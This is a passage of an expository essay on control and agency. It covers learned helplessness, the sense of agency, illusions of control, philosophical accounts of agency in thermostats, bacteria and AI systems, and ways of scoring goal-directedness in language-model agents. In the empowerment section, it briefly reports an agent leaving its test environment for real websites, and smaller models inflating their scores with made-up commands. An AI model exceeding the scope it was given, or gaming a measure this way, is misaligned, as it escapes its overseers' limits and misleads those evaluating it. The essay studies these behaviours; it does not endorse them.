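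The dogs' results fit either theory. The evidence for the new one comes mostly from male rats that could end shocks to their tails by turning a wheel. When experimenters switched off the medial prefrontal cortex during the shocks, these rats turned the wheel just as efficiently but later behaved as passively as yoked rats. This is hard to explain with the old theory, because turning the wheel had ended the shocks, so the rats had no reason to learn that their actions were useless. When experimenters activated the same area in yoked rats, those rats later escaped well, although they had never had control.

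The new theory also explains why helplessness in these experiments usually wears off within two or three days, which is about how long the brainstem cells stay oversensitive. The protection from having had control lasts longer. Rats that could control shocks at 35 days old still resisted the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later.

People may be able to learn control, as animals seem to. *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* reports that people tried less often to avoid something unpleasant after repeated experience without control, and that having control in a new setting reversed this. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, hypothesise that teaching people to recognise control might help treat depression.

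Baratta and colleagues report that female rats learned to turn the wheel as efficiently as males, but control did not protect them. The females seemed to learn the response as a habit, using a different brain circuit, and a drug that shifted them away from that circuit did protect them. A male and a female could therefore have the same contingency and turn the wheel equally well, yet behave quite differently the next day. How well an animal escapes later is thus a poor measure of how much control it had, although it is evidence of what control did to it.

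### Actors and spectators

To learn that she has control, a person has to distinguish an outcome that depends on what she does from one that is merely predictable. A passenger on a familiar bus route can predict every turn as well as the driver can, but she doesn't control any of them. Ligneul and colleagues designed a task to find out how people make this distinction.

Participants saw a circle, a square or a triangle and chose between two of three possible colours, after which another shape appeared. The colour they chose determined the next shape under two hidden rules, while only the current shape mattered under two others. The rules sometimes failed at random, and they changed without warning. After six or seven choices, participants had to predict which shape would follow if they chose, say, blue at the circle, and which if they chose yellow instead. Giving two different answers implied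 that they thought their choice mattered. Participants received no rewards or punishments during the exploration, so they had no reason to confuse having control with being rewarded.

The researchers measured control by transfer entropy, which is the number of bits that an action adds to what the current state already tells you about the next one:

transfer entropy = H(*S*′|*S*) − H(*S*′|*S*,*A*)

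Here *S* is the current shape, *A* is the colour chosen and *S*′ is the next shape. Suppose someone chooses at random between two colours. Each colour leads to its own shape 90% of the time and to the other colour's shape 10% of the time. The current shape leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the next. Knowing the colour as well reduces this to 0.47 bits, so transfer entropy is 0.53 bits. If the current shape instead predicts the next one 90% of the time whatever the colour, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits with or without the colour, and transfer entropy is zero. Someone who knows the rule can predict the next shape equally well in both cases, but has control over it only in the first.

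Ligneul and colleagues proposed that people estimate something similar by keeping two sets of expectations. A "spectator" model predicts the next shape from the current shape alone, and an "actor" model also uses the chosen colour. After each trial, the person compares the probabilities that the two models had given to the shape that appeared. If the actor model gave it 0.9 and the spectator model gave it 0.5, the difference of 0.4 is evidence of control. A running estimate, Ω (omega), then moves part of the way towards that difference:

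Ω ← Ω + α(*p*_actor − *p*_spectator − Ω)

If Ω starts at 0.1 and the learning rate α is 0.2, Ω rises to 0.16. Once Ω passes a personal threshold, the person relies mainly on the actor model to make predictions.

The researchers ran the task with 50 people, then with 32 people in a brain scanner, and then with 54 people who had first received electric shocks. In the first group, the two-model theory was right 72.1% of the time about whether a participant would give two different answers, compared with 66.5% for a theory with only the actor model. The advantage is modest because an actor model can eventually learn that colour makes no difference, although it takes longer to adjust when the rules keep changing. Reaction times also supported the two-model theory, since people slowed down after shapes that either model had predicted were unlikely. In the scanner, activity in the medial prefrontal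 cortex tracked the difference between the two models' errors, which fits the work on rats.

People also used a shortcut. Only one of the four rules ever let the same shape appear twice in a row, and that rule gave participants control. In the first group, participants gave different answers 82.3% of the time under this rule and 75.6% under the other controllable one, so they weren't relying purely on a general estimate of their influence.

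The shock experiment used a yoked design. Half the participants could learn which of six keys would prevent a shock, and the other half received the same sequence of shocks whatever they pressed. Afterwards, the fitted thresholds were higher in the group without control, as if they needed more evidence before treating the shapes as controllable. Their answers showed this less clearly. They gave identical predictions for the two colours somewhat more often, but the difference was barely significant on a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.045), which looks for an effect in one direction. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.09.

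Ligneul and colleagues take this to mean that inescapable shock biases people against believing they have control. But both groups received shocks, so the experiment doesn't show whether losing control raised the threshold or having control lowered it. A group without shocks would have helped to separate these explanations. Maier and Seligman's old and new theories differ on much the same question.

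### Complete control and zero bits

Suppose a participant likes the circle. Under the rule that allows repeats, she always chooses the colour that leads to it, and the rule never fails, so she sees circle after circle. The next shape can already be predicted from the current one, so knowing her choice adds nothing. Both terms in the formula are zero, and so is transfer entropy, although she gets what she wants every time.

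Occasional failures of the rule wouldn't change this. If she always responded to a square with the colour that brought back the circle, her choice would still be predictable from the current shape and would add no information. The heating system with a fixed response to each temperature scored zero for the same reason.

She would have to vary her behaviour to reveal her control. If the rule never failed and she chose the other colour a tenth of the time, transfer entropy would be 0.47 bits. If she chose between the colours at random, it would reach 1 bit. Empowerment, which takes the best case over possible actions, would be 1 bit however she chose. Transfer entropy measures how much her actual choices reveal about her influence, and someone content with her situation has little reason to vary them.

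Transfer entropy, like mutual information, can be positive when there is no control. If the child with the toy steering wheel turns it just before each bend, the toy's position helps predict the car's next direction, even for someone who knows the car's current direction. Ligneul and colleagues could treat transfer entropy as a measure of causal influence because they had written the rules and knew that nothing else influenced both the choices and the shapes.

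### When a movement feels like someone else's

People judge their own control partly by how acting feels. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two ways the sense of agency can be mistaken. In a false positive, a person feels she did something she didn't do. In a false negative, she did something but doesn't feel responsible for the result.

The best-known explanation of the feeling of control is the comparator account. When the brain sends a command to move, it also predicts how the movement will feel and look. The movement feels self-made if the prediction matches the sensory feedback, and may feel externally caused if it doesn't.

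Tickling provides some evidence for the predictions. Most people can't tickle themselves, supposedly because the brain predicts the touch and weakens the sensation. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert had people use one hand to move a robot arm that stroked their other palm. The longer the robot delayed the stroke, up to about a third of a second, the more it tickled. In later work by Blakemore, Frith and others, patients who heard voices or felt that outside forces controlled them found their own touch about as intense as the experimenter's, which suggests that their predictions were faulty.

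Some people with schizophrenia have delusions of control. A man may reach for a comb, pick it up and comb his hair, all as he intended, and be convinced that somebody else was moving his arm. His measured success rate at combing would be close to normal. Delusions of control are nearly the reverse of anarchic hand, where the person has lost control of the movement.

His control may still be slightly impaired. In 1989, Frith and John Done found that patients with these delusions were worse than other patients at correcting a wrong movement before they could see its result. Correcting it that early requires predicting where the movement is heading, so a faulty comparator could weaken both control and the feeling of control.

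The comparator account doesn't explain the whole delusion. A missing match might make a movement feel strange, but it wouldn't suggest that a neighbour or a government was responsible. Healthy people who see their own movements on a delayed video also get a mismatch, but they blame the video. Many researchers think the patient also has a problem evaluating beliefs, which would explain why he accepts such an unlikely idea and keeps believing it.

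### Lottery tickets and green lights

Healthy people often feel control they don't have. In 1975, Ellen Langer reported a study of office workers who had each bought a one-dollar lottery ticket. Some had picked their ticket and others had received one without choosing. When a colleague asked to buy the tickets from them, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. Langer called this an illusion of control, since choosing a ticket doesn't make it more likely to win. But the prices don't prove that people believed it did, because they might have become attached to the tickets they picked.

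In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students directly how much control they had over a green light. The students chose whether to press a button, saw whether the light came on, and then rated their control. When pressing made a difference, the ratings were fairly accurate. When the light came on 75% of the time whatever they did, students who weren't depressed thought they had a fair amount of control. Depressed students gave lower and more accurate ratings. This became the main evidence for depressive realism, the idea that depressed people see their own control more accurately because they lack a comforting illusion.

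The finding has not held up well. Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues published a replication in 2022 with 248 people online and 134 students. Neither group showed depressive realism. Depression made little difference among the students, and in the online group, people with more symptoms overestimated their control more. Alloy and Abramson had used small groups of students, so this one failed replication deserves more weight than it would against a large, well-supported effect.

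Some illusions of control may be sampling errors. Suppose a man gets 40 chances to press a useless button, and a light comes on 75% of the time whether or not he presses. He wants the light, so he presses 36 times, which leaves only four trials to show him what happens when he doesn't. There is a 26% chance that the light will come on in two or fewer of those four. If it does, and it also comes on after about 75% of his presses, the difference between the two rates (the contingency) will appear to be 0.25 or more, although the true figure is zero. In the 1990s, Helena Matute found that people who were trying to obtain an outcome tended to respond at nearly every opportunity and to develop the illusion. People who were trying to find out how much control they had responded about half the time and judged their control much more accurately.

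### The shrinking quarter-second

When asked about control, people may guess what the experimenter wants to hear, so researchers looked for an indirect measure. In 2002, Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras had people press a key, which produced a tone a quarter of a second later. The participants watched a fast clock hand and reported when they had pressed the key or when they had heard the tone. They placed the key press 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier than in trials where only one of the events occurred. Together, these shifts in effect shortened the perceived interval from 250 milliseconds to 189.

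When the researchers instead made a finger twitch with a magnetic pulse to the brain, the interval seemed to lengthen by 58 milliseconds. They concluded that people perceive intentional actions and their effects as closer together in time, a phenomenon that became known as intentional binding. In many later experiments, researchers treated it as a measure of the sense of agency that didn't depend on people's opinions about themselves.

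But binding also occurs without intentional action. Marc Buehner found in 2012 that people perceived a shortened interval when a machine pressed the key, as long as they believed the press caused what followed. In 2019, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to show people a lifelike copy of their own hand pressing a button while their real hand stayed still. The interval between the press and the tone that followed seemed to shrink about as much as when they pressed the button themselves.

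The most likely explanation is that people perceive any two events as closer together in time when they think one caused the other. The magnetic pulse in the first experiment produced a twitch that nobody would expect to cause a tone, so the comparison changed both whether people intended the movement and whether it seemed to cause the tone. Binding may still be stronger for one's own actions in some conditions, but a shorter perceived interval does not by itself show that anyone felt in control.

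### Control that people have and control they think they have

Beliefs about control can have some of the same effects as control itself. Hiroto (1974) found that telling people a task depended on chance impaired their attempts to escape loud noise in much the same way as earlier exposure to noise they couldn't stop. *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions* (Meier, Meine and colleagues, 2025) measured both actual and perceived control in one experiment.

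Participants received bursts of noise together with unpleasant electric shocks. In each of 45 trials, a shape appeared and they had to press one of three keys. For 50 people, the right key for that shape ended the shocks. For 80 others, the keys did nothing, and the length of each trial matched the average for people with control. All of them had been told that correct presses would work. After every nine trials, they rated on a seven-point scale how much control they felt they had.

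Average ratings followed the facts, but weakly. People with control gave 3.39, and the two groups without it gave 2.67 and 2.21. The researchers then sorted people by how their ratings developed over the experiment:

| | Stayed low | Rose | Stayed medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could stop the shocks (50 people) | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| Could not (80 people) | 42 | 7 | 31 |

Nearly half of the people without control (47.5%) weren't in the low-rating group. A steady medium rating was almost useless for judging whether someone had control, because 60% of the people who gave one had no control, compared with 62% of everyone who received shocks. A rising rating was much more informative, since three quarters of the people who gave one did have control. Felt control seems to have been most reliable when people were learning something.

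The eight people who had control but felt they had little were probably right. They pressed the correct key only 26% of the time, no better than guessing among three keys. The keys worked, but someone who doesn't know which one to press is in much the same position as the hotel guest with the mislabelled taps.

People whose ratings of control stayed low reported a larger rise in depressed mood than those whose ratings stayed medium. Whether they could really stop the shocks made no significant difference to this. Meier and colleagues suggest that a slightly exaggerated feeling of control may be good for people. That goes further than their results, because the experiment didn't assign participants to feel more or less control. A person whose mood was sinking might have rated everything lower, including her control. The researchers tried to strengthen one group's confidence by telling them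 that they coped with difficulties better than 91% of people and asking them to recall past successes, but this changed neither their confidence nor their mood.

Fielder, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sense of control buffers against stress*, tested 768 adults on a task in which felt control was easier to change. Most participants had to stop a spinning wheel at the right place. The researchers varied the wheel's speed, the target's size and how quickly the wheel slowed down, and people's ratings of control followed these differences reasonably well. The typical correlation between a person's ratings and a simple formula's predictions was 0.54 in the first study and 0.69 in the second. People also felt more stress when they felt less control, even after the researchers allowed for how often they won and how hard they found the task.

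In the second study, 201 people played an easily controlled version of the game and 94 watched calm videos. Everyone then faced a new source of stress, which for some was the prospect of a test designed to make people anxious. Stress ratings rose by an average of 12.8 points among the players and 20.6 among the viewers. This is better evidence of cause and effect than Meier and colleagues had, because the researchers chose who played and who watched. But the players also had a task to succeed at and a real effect on the wheel. Fielder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of feeling in control from that of being in control. A group that played an equally rewarding game but felt less control would be a better comparison than the viewers.

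People who believe strongly in their own control don't always persist. In the vehicle game, Mancinelli and colleagues found that players who generally saw themselves as responsible for what happened to them learned faster from failure that a distant goal was out of reach. Players who believed this less kept trying for the nearly impossible prizes. The analysis included only 35 players, so the result needs repeating. It makes sense, though, because someone who thinks the outcome depended on her can learn more from a failure than someone who blames luck.

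### Monitoring one's own control

Some of the disagreement about felt control arises because researchers measure different things under one name. In *The Experience of Trying*, Shepherd (2016) notes that some scientists use "sense of agency" for the experience of being able to move one's limbs voluntarily, and others for the experience of controlling one's actions and their consequences. Reddy (2020), in *The Explicit Sense of Agency*, argues that experiments that ask people about agency measure a judgement, not a feeling. A participant who says she controlled a green light may be reporting a conclusion about the light without having had any special feeling.

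*Salvaging the "sense of agency"*, by Shepherd, treats the sense of agency as a set of feelings that arise when the mind monitors its own control of action. Some concern how well an action is going, such as the feeling that it is smooth or reliable. Others concern how demanding it is, such as effort or strain. Shepherd thinks these feelings help people decide how to carry on, much as a feeling of uncertainty might make someone check a sum again.

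Ratings of control seem more useful when they separate how well a person controls an action from how much effort or pain it takes. A woman who is successfully but painfully holding back a tic could reasonably give a high or a low number if a researcher asked her for one rating of how much control she felt. Asking separately how well she was holding it back and how much it hurt would get a better answer.

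Shepherd's proposal also implies that people should judge their control best when they are guiding something as it happens and can feel it going wrong. A pianist whose fingers are cold can feel the notes becoming uneven and slow down before she makes a mistake. The lottery player gets no such signal, because picking a winning ticket is no different from picking a losing one. An experiment could test this by secretly making a task harder to steer in one condition and its final outcome more random in another, then checking which change people notice first and whether they adjust what they are doing.

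## Do thermostats, bacteria and AI systems have a small degree of agency?

The people, dogs and rats in those experiments could all act, and the experiments tested how much they controlled. It is less clear whether a thermostat or a bacterium acts at all, although each reliably produces some effect. They may have a little agency if the capacity comes in degrees, but however well they work, they may have none if it requires meeting a threshold.

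In an old-fashioned thermostat set to 20 degrees, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools. At 19.5 degrees it closes an electrical contact, which turns on the heating. As the room warms, the strip bends back, and at 20.5 degrees the contact opens and the heating turns off. If someone opens a window, the room takes longer to reach 20.5 degrees, so the heating stays on longer.

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating several long filaments. When they all turn one way, they push the cell forward in a fairly straight run that lasts about a second. When some of them reverse, the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second and ends up facing a nearly random direction. Receptors on the cell's surface bind sugar. Chemical tags on the receptors change more slowly than the binding does, so they reflect the sugar concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising,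 the cell becomes less likely to tumble, so runs towards the sugar last longer.

Suppose the cell can only swim straight towards the sugar or straight away from it, at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs average 1.3 seconds towards the sugar and 1 second away. On average, it gets about 2.4 micrometres closer each second, roughly its own length, without steering. If the length of each run varies randomly around those averages, the cell has about a 74% chance of being closer to the sugar after one minute than at the start, and a 93% chance after five.

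### Whose target is it?

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) requires three things of an agent. It must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without needing an observer to define the boundary. It must be the source of its own activity. And it must regulate that activity by norms that arise from its own organisation, and by which it can succeed or fail.

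They show with examples why each condition is needed. Sugar may seep through a cell's membrane and benefit the cell, but the cell isn't doing anything. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the one acting. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they don't serve any of her norms.

Being the source of an activity is hard to define. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on the idea that an agent changes the conditions of its own interaction with the world, as a diver does by jumping off a cliff and a gliding bird does by tilting its wings. The definition can't require an agent to supply the energy, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. The source is also hard to identify from statistics, because someone who slips off a cliff falls in almost exactly the same way as someone who dives.

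A thermostat fails at least two of the conditions. A factory made it, an electrician repairs it, and the householder chooses the temperature. If the room freezes, the thermostat isn't harmed. A bacterium builds and repairs its own membrane and will die if it doesn't find enough food, so its swimming counts as agency on this account. But the account's example is a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism, and *E. coli* fits less well. Its receptors respond to particular molecules whether or not they nourish it, so it will swim towards some chemicals that it can't use.

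Longin (2020) argues in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems meet these conditions. Their hardware or software separates them from their surroundings, they use computing resources to affect those surroundings, and they pursue the goals that their programmers gave them. But this weakens the last condition, which requires the system to generate its own norms. If a goal set by a programmer is enough, a thermostat should also meet the condition when a householder sets its temperature.

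*Transforming Agency* (2024) applies the same conditions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and concludes that they fail all three because people maintain them, their training goals come from outside, and they respond passively to prompts. The objection about passivity is weaker for a model that works through a long task using software tools, and the paper accepts that such additions make the model more of a source of its own activity. The objection about goals applies however capable the model is, so on this view an AI agent that could run a company for a year would still lack the agency a bacterium has.

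That conclusion is hard to accept without a good reason why norms must come from self-maintenance. People often act against their bodies' needs, as a hunger striker does. *Transforming Agency* can explain her behavior because it also allows norms to come from a self-sustaining network of habits. But if habits can supply norms, it is less obvious why dispositions acquired in training never could. Defenders can reply that her habits persist because she keeps acting on them, whereas a model's dispositions stay fixed whether or not anyone runs it. This difference is real, but it would shrink if a system kept learning from its own work.

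The philosopher Tyler Burge's idea of primitive agency is less demanding. Roughly, a whole organism must produce the behaviour by coordinating its own parts, and the behaviour must serve the organism's needs. The organism doesn't have to perceive or represent anything. Burge counts the swimming of a paramecium, a single-celled creature that moves by beating tiny hairs, and a bacterium's swimming seems similar. A thermostat has no needs for its switching to serve. White blood cells are harder to classify. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) describes a film from the 1950s in which one pursues a zigzagging bacterium, catches it and devours it. This looks more like agency than anything *E. coli* does, but the cell is only part of an organism.

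According to Daniel Dennett, a system has goals if treating it as having beliefs and goals is a useful way to predict its behaviour, regardless of its needs or origins. He calls this taking the intentional stance, and distinguishes it from predicting a system from its physical make-up or its design. We can predict that a thermostat will keep the heating on when someone opens a window because it "wants" the room at 20 degrees, but we can predict that just as well by knowing how its metal strip works. Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's move from its code, while assuming that it is trying to win the queen often works. Since usefulness comes in degrees, Dennett's test fits the view that agency does too, and by this test a thermostat has very little.

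### Five scores

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses Dennett's idea for the lowest level of goal-directedness and adds four more dimensions of agency. Autonomy is the ability to start acting without being prompted and, at a higher level, to learn rather than rely on what a designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. Planning requires having learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because they lead to others. Intentionality means acting for reasons, which Dung thinks may require being able to reflect on those reasons and reject them.

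The table applies the profile to a thermostat, a chess program and an AI agent, which here means a language model that can use a computer to carry out tasks.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Chess program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal, since it keeps one quantity steady | High, if it compares the results of possible moves | High, though people usually supply the goal |
| Autonomy | Needs no prompting, but learns nothing | Waits for a move, though some programs learned by playing themselves | Waits for a task, then works without further prompting |
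| Efficacy | Turns real heating on and off | Affects only the game | Can change files, send messages and place orders |
| Planning | None | Many moves ahead, within chess | Many steps ahead, in many kinds of task |
| Intentionality | None | Probably none | Disputed |

Dung compares whole profiles using the cautious rule from the baker example. Under this rule, the thermostat and the chess program can't be ranked, because the thermostat has a greater effect on the world but only the chess program plans. Unless setting the dial counts as a prompt, even the AI agent doesn't clearly outrank the thermostat, because the thermostat needs no prompting.

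Dung's account also has a threshold, which the thermostat barely meets. Dung holds that nothing without goals is an agent. A robot that moved entirely at random could start moving by itself and affect the world, but it would have no goals. A pocket calculator has no goals either, since there is no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use seven dimensions of agency and are similarly generous in attributing it. They see little reason to deny that a sponge larva is an agent, since it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. They take the same view of a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts work when the floor gets dusty, but think a motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency. They note that people still set most of the goals of today's AI agents, which are free mainly to choose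 sub-goals and carry out plans.

Defenders of strict thresholds reply that having some of the qualities of an agent doesn't make something an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, compare an electric door with a cat. Nothing is up to the door, but it can be up to the cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, though not whether it sheds hair. They think the difference is that an agent's behaviour reflects what it has experienced and learned as an individual. In their view, single-celled organisms regulate themselves but aren't agents, because their responses depend on what kind of organism they are and not on their individual histories. They also think the distinction between agents and non-agents matters in practice, since we rely on machines but trust agents with responsibilities.

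Their practical point seems right, but a threshold can be set on a graded quantity, as a pass mark is set on exam scores. How far an individual's past affects its behaviour is a matter of degree. Even *E. coli* responds differently to the same amount of sugar depending on what it encountered in the previous few seconds. One could reasonably say that a few seconds of memory is too little, but that is a judgement about where to set the threshold.

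### Scoring language models

Several groups have tried to put numbers on AI agents. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how able a model is from how fully it uses its ability:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of the available blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was typically off by 10% of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, one reading is typically off by 0.8 centimetres and the average of sixteen readings by 0.2. The researchers also asked each model to estimate the height of a single block, to find out how well it could measure. They then simulated the towers the model would build if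 it measured that well in the tower task.

With five blocks, choosing two at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and choosing the best two gives 17.5. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17.3, but it averages 16.8. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain its measuring ability allows, which is 1.8 ÷ 2.3, or 0.78.

The researchers tested eight models, the newest of them from early 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it. Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others,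 so the goal-directedness score probably reflects a fairly stable property of the models.

A model that was equally careless in both tasks would get a perfect score, because the formula would count its carelessness as a lack of ability. Everitt and colleagues recognise this and assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. The formula also measures only how fully a system uses its abilities, so a working thermostat would presumably score 1, because it uses its few abilities fully.

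A test by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, comes closer to measuring content sensitivity. A fairly small model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to find its way through simple mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with a key about two thirds of the time. The model's behaviour partly followed what keys are usually for, even when the key in the maze had no use.

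They also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the maze, including the model's estimate of its own position and the goal's. The model's moves broadly fitted that map. Comparing the map with the moves helps distinguish an agent that has lost track of its goal from one that is heading for the wrong place because its map is wrong.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates empowerment from written records of agents at work. Empowerment is the amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to later events. Like the actor and spectator models, the program predicts later observations with and without the agent's action, and the improvement from including the action measures how much it matters. In small puzzles where the researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates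 ranked situations in nearly the right order, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

When a model was not allowed to reason in words before each move, its score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid with movable boxes and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Other tests used copies of real websites. In one, an agent had to find a username and password before it could manage an online shop. Entering valid details scored 0.27 bits on average, and entering invalid ones scored −0.09. True information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects errors in the approximation. Nobody had told the program that logging in was important, so a measure like this might help people notice when an agent gains access to something new.

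High scores sometimes had nothing to do with competence. On the copy of Reddit, the model Qwen did badly at its tasks but scored about as high as better models, because in 40% of its runs it went to real websites outside the test. In a customer-service test where every model failed more than 90% of tasks, the smaller models scored higher because they made up invalid commands and got back a variety of error messages. In both cases the agents' actions affected what they saw next, but not in the way they had been asked to.

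Like transfer entropy, the score depends on what the agent actually does, so an agent that always made the same excellent choice in each situation would score zero.

### Does the answer depend on the frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system has agency only relative to a frame, which is a set of four choices. They start from the conditions in *Defining Agency* and split the condition about norms into two, having goals and adapting to pursue them.

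To judge whether a system has any agency, we first have to decide where it ends. A person feeling her way with a stick could be counted with or without the stick, and a thermostat could be the metal strip alone or the strip and the boiler. Whether the system is the source of its actions then depends on which variables we include in the causal model, since one set may show an agent and another may not. We also need a test for goals, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have the goal of giving that output, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Finally, we have to say what counts as adapting. A thermostat that turns the heating on in the cold is adapting if any change in output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule it follows.

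Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that there is often more than one reasonable choice, not that all choices are equally good. If we open a window and the broken thermostat's output stays the same, we have evidence that it isn't regulating the temperature. We could still say its goal is to produce that output, but this predicts nothing more than saying it is stuck. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing frames by how well they predict and explain. A bacterium makes its own membrane, which puts some limits on where we can draw its boundary. But some bacteria release enzymes that digest food outside the cell, and the biological facts don't determine whether those enzymes are part of the agent.

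Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. They look for it in how a system processes information, and distinguish three classes. Class I systems have no memory, and their output is just the input made larger or smaller, plus noise. Class II systems have a memory, but the rule by which they respond never changes. In Class III, the rule itself changes with the system's own earlier output:

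response now = rule now applied to input now, plus noise

next rule = update of (rule now, response now)

They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough. Their example of a Class III system is a simulated electrical component that slowly adjusts its sensitivity to recent activity.

Thermostats are hard to place in this scheme. It puts classic on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use both names for the same kind of device. In Class I, one should be able to work out the input from the output, but one can't work out how cold the room is from the fact that the heating is on. The thermostat described earlier also has a memory, because at exactly 20 degrees it may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm. In the paper's simulation of a thermostat, a clock does the switching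 regardless of the input, which makes it more like a timer.

A deeper problem is that the line between Class II and Class III depends on how we describe a system. Imagine a thermostat that records how long the room took to warm up yesterday and starts earlier today if it took too long. We could say that its rule has changed, or that it follows one fixed rule, "start early enough, given yesterday's time", and remembers one more number. Any Class III system with a fixed way of updating its rule can be redescribed as following a fixed rule with more memory. *E. coli* can go in either class, depending on whether we count the tags on its receptors as part of its memory or its rule. So to use the hierarchy, we have to decide what counts as adaptation, which is one of the questions that make up a frame. The hierarchy could still be useful if everyone agreed on the answer, but it doesn't show that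 agency is independent of such choices.

### A thermostat, a bacterium and a patient

Suppose a person with locked-in paralysis spells by blinking while a helper recites the alphabet, and 95% of the letters come out as she intended. Suppose also that a thermostat keeps a room within a degree of its target for 99% of the winter, and that a bacterium can swim only towards sugar or away from it.

We can measure empowerment over a single choice. The thermostat's contact is either open or closed, so it has 1 bit. The bacterium can keep running or tumble, but a tumble leaves it facing the same way half the time, so it has only 0.32 bits. The patient chooses among 26 letters, and if her errors are spread evenly over the other 25, she has about 4.2 bits.

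| Measure | Thermostat | Bacterium | Patient | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the task | 99% of the winter | 74% after a minute | 95% of letters | Thermostat, patient, bacterium |
| Empowerment per choice | 1 bit | 0.32 bits | 4.2 bits | Patient, thermostat, bacterium |
| The three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues | Fails | Passes | Passes | Patient and bacterium level, then thermostat |
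| Dung's efficacy | Some | Some | Almost none | Thermostat and bacterium level, then patient |
| Dung's planning | None | None | High | Patient, then thermostat and bacterium level |

Each of the three comes last or joint last on at least one measure. The order can also change within a measure. If the bacterium has ten minutes instead of one, its success rate rises to about 98%, above the patient's. These success rates are for three quite different tasks, so they are weak evidence of which has more control overall.

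The patient's low score for efficacy is the hardest to accept. Dung holds that people with locked-in syndrome have diminished agency because they can hardly affect the world without someone's help, although they score highly on every other dimension. But a patient who dictates a book is using her helper as a means, and on Kelley's account she can control what the book says. A thermostat also needs a boiler to heat a room, but this doesn't lower its score, because only help from other agents counts against a system on this dimension.

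## Does more control bring more responsibility or higher moral status?

Nobody would blame a patient who can only blink for failing to catch a hot drink before it spills on a visitor. But hardly anyone thinks she matters less than other people because she can do so little. Losing control can therefore remove blame without lowering moral status, which is how much a being's interests count for its own sake. Some philosophers nevertheless think that both responsibility and moral status depend partly on a being's degree of agency.

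### The friend who didn't come to the airport

*Responsibility and Control* (1998), by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, gives the best-known account of the control that responsibility requires. On their account, the mechanism that produced the action, such as ordinary deliberation, must respond to reasons. It must both recognise reasons (be receptive) and produce action on them (be reactive).

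The account of responsibility discussed in Coates and Swenson (2012), *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, sets a fairly high standard for receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons. A responsible person must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that someone else could understand. Coates and Swenson give the example of a man who thinks $1,000 is too much for a Super Bowl ticket. If he didn't also think that $1,001 or $2,000 was too much, he wouldn't have grasped what was wrong with the price. The standard for reactivity, the capacity to act on reasons, is very low. It requires only one possible situation in which the same mechanism is at work, the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she acts on that reason.

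Coates and Swenson then imagine two friends who each promise to collect you from the airport and don't come. Marcia knew she ought to go, but she was depressed and couldn't get herself off the couch. Thomas also knew, but he stayed home to watch one of his favourite films on television. Both would have left home for a million dollars or to escape a fire, so both pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, yet Thomas seems more to blame.

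Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as all-or-nothing above a threshold and allow only blameworthiness to vary. Coates and Swenson think responsibility and blameworthiness both come in degrees, and that the degree depends on how different things would have to be for the person to respond. Thomas would have gone if he had felt slightly less lazy or the film had been duller, whereas Marcia would have gone only if something like the fire had happened.

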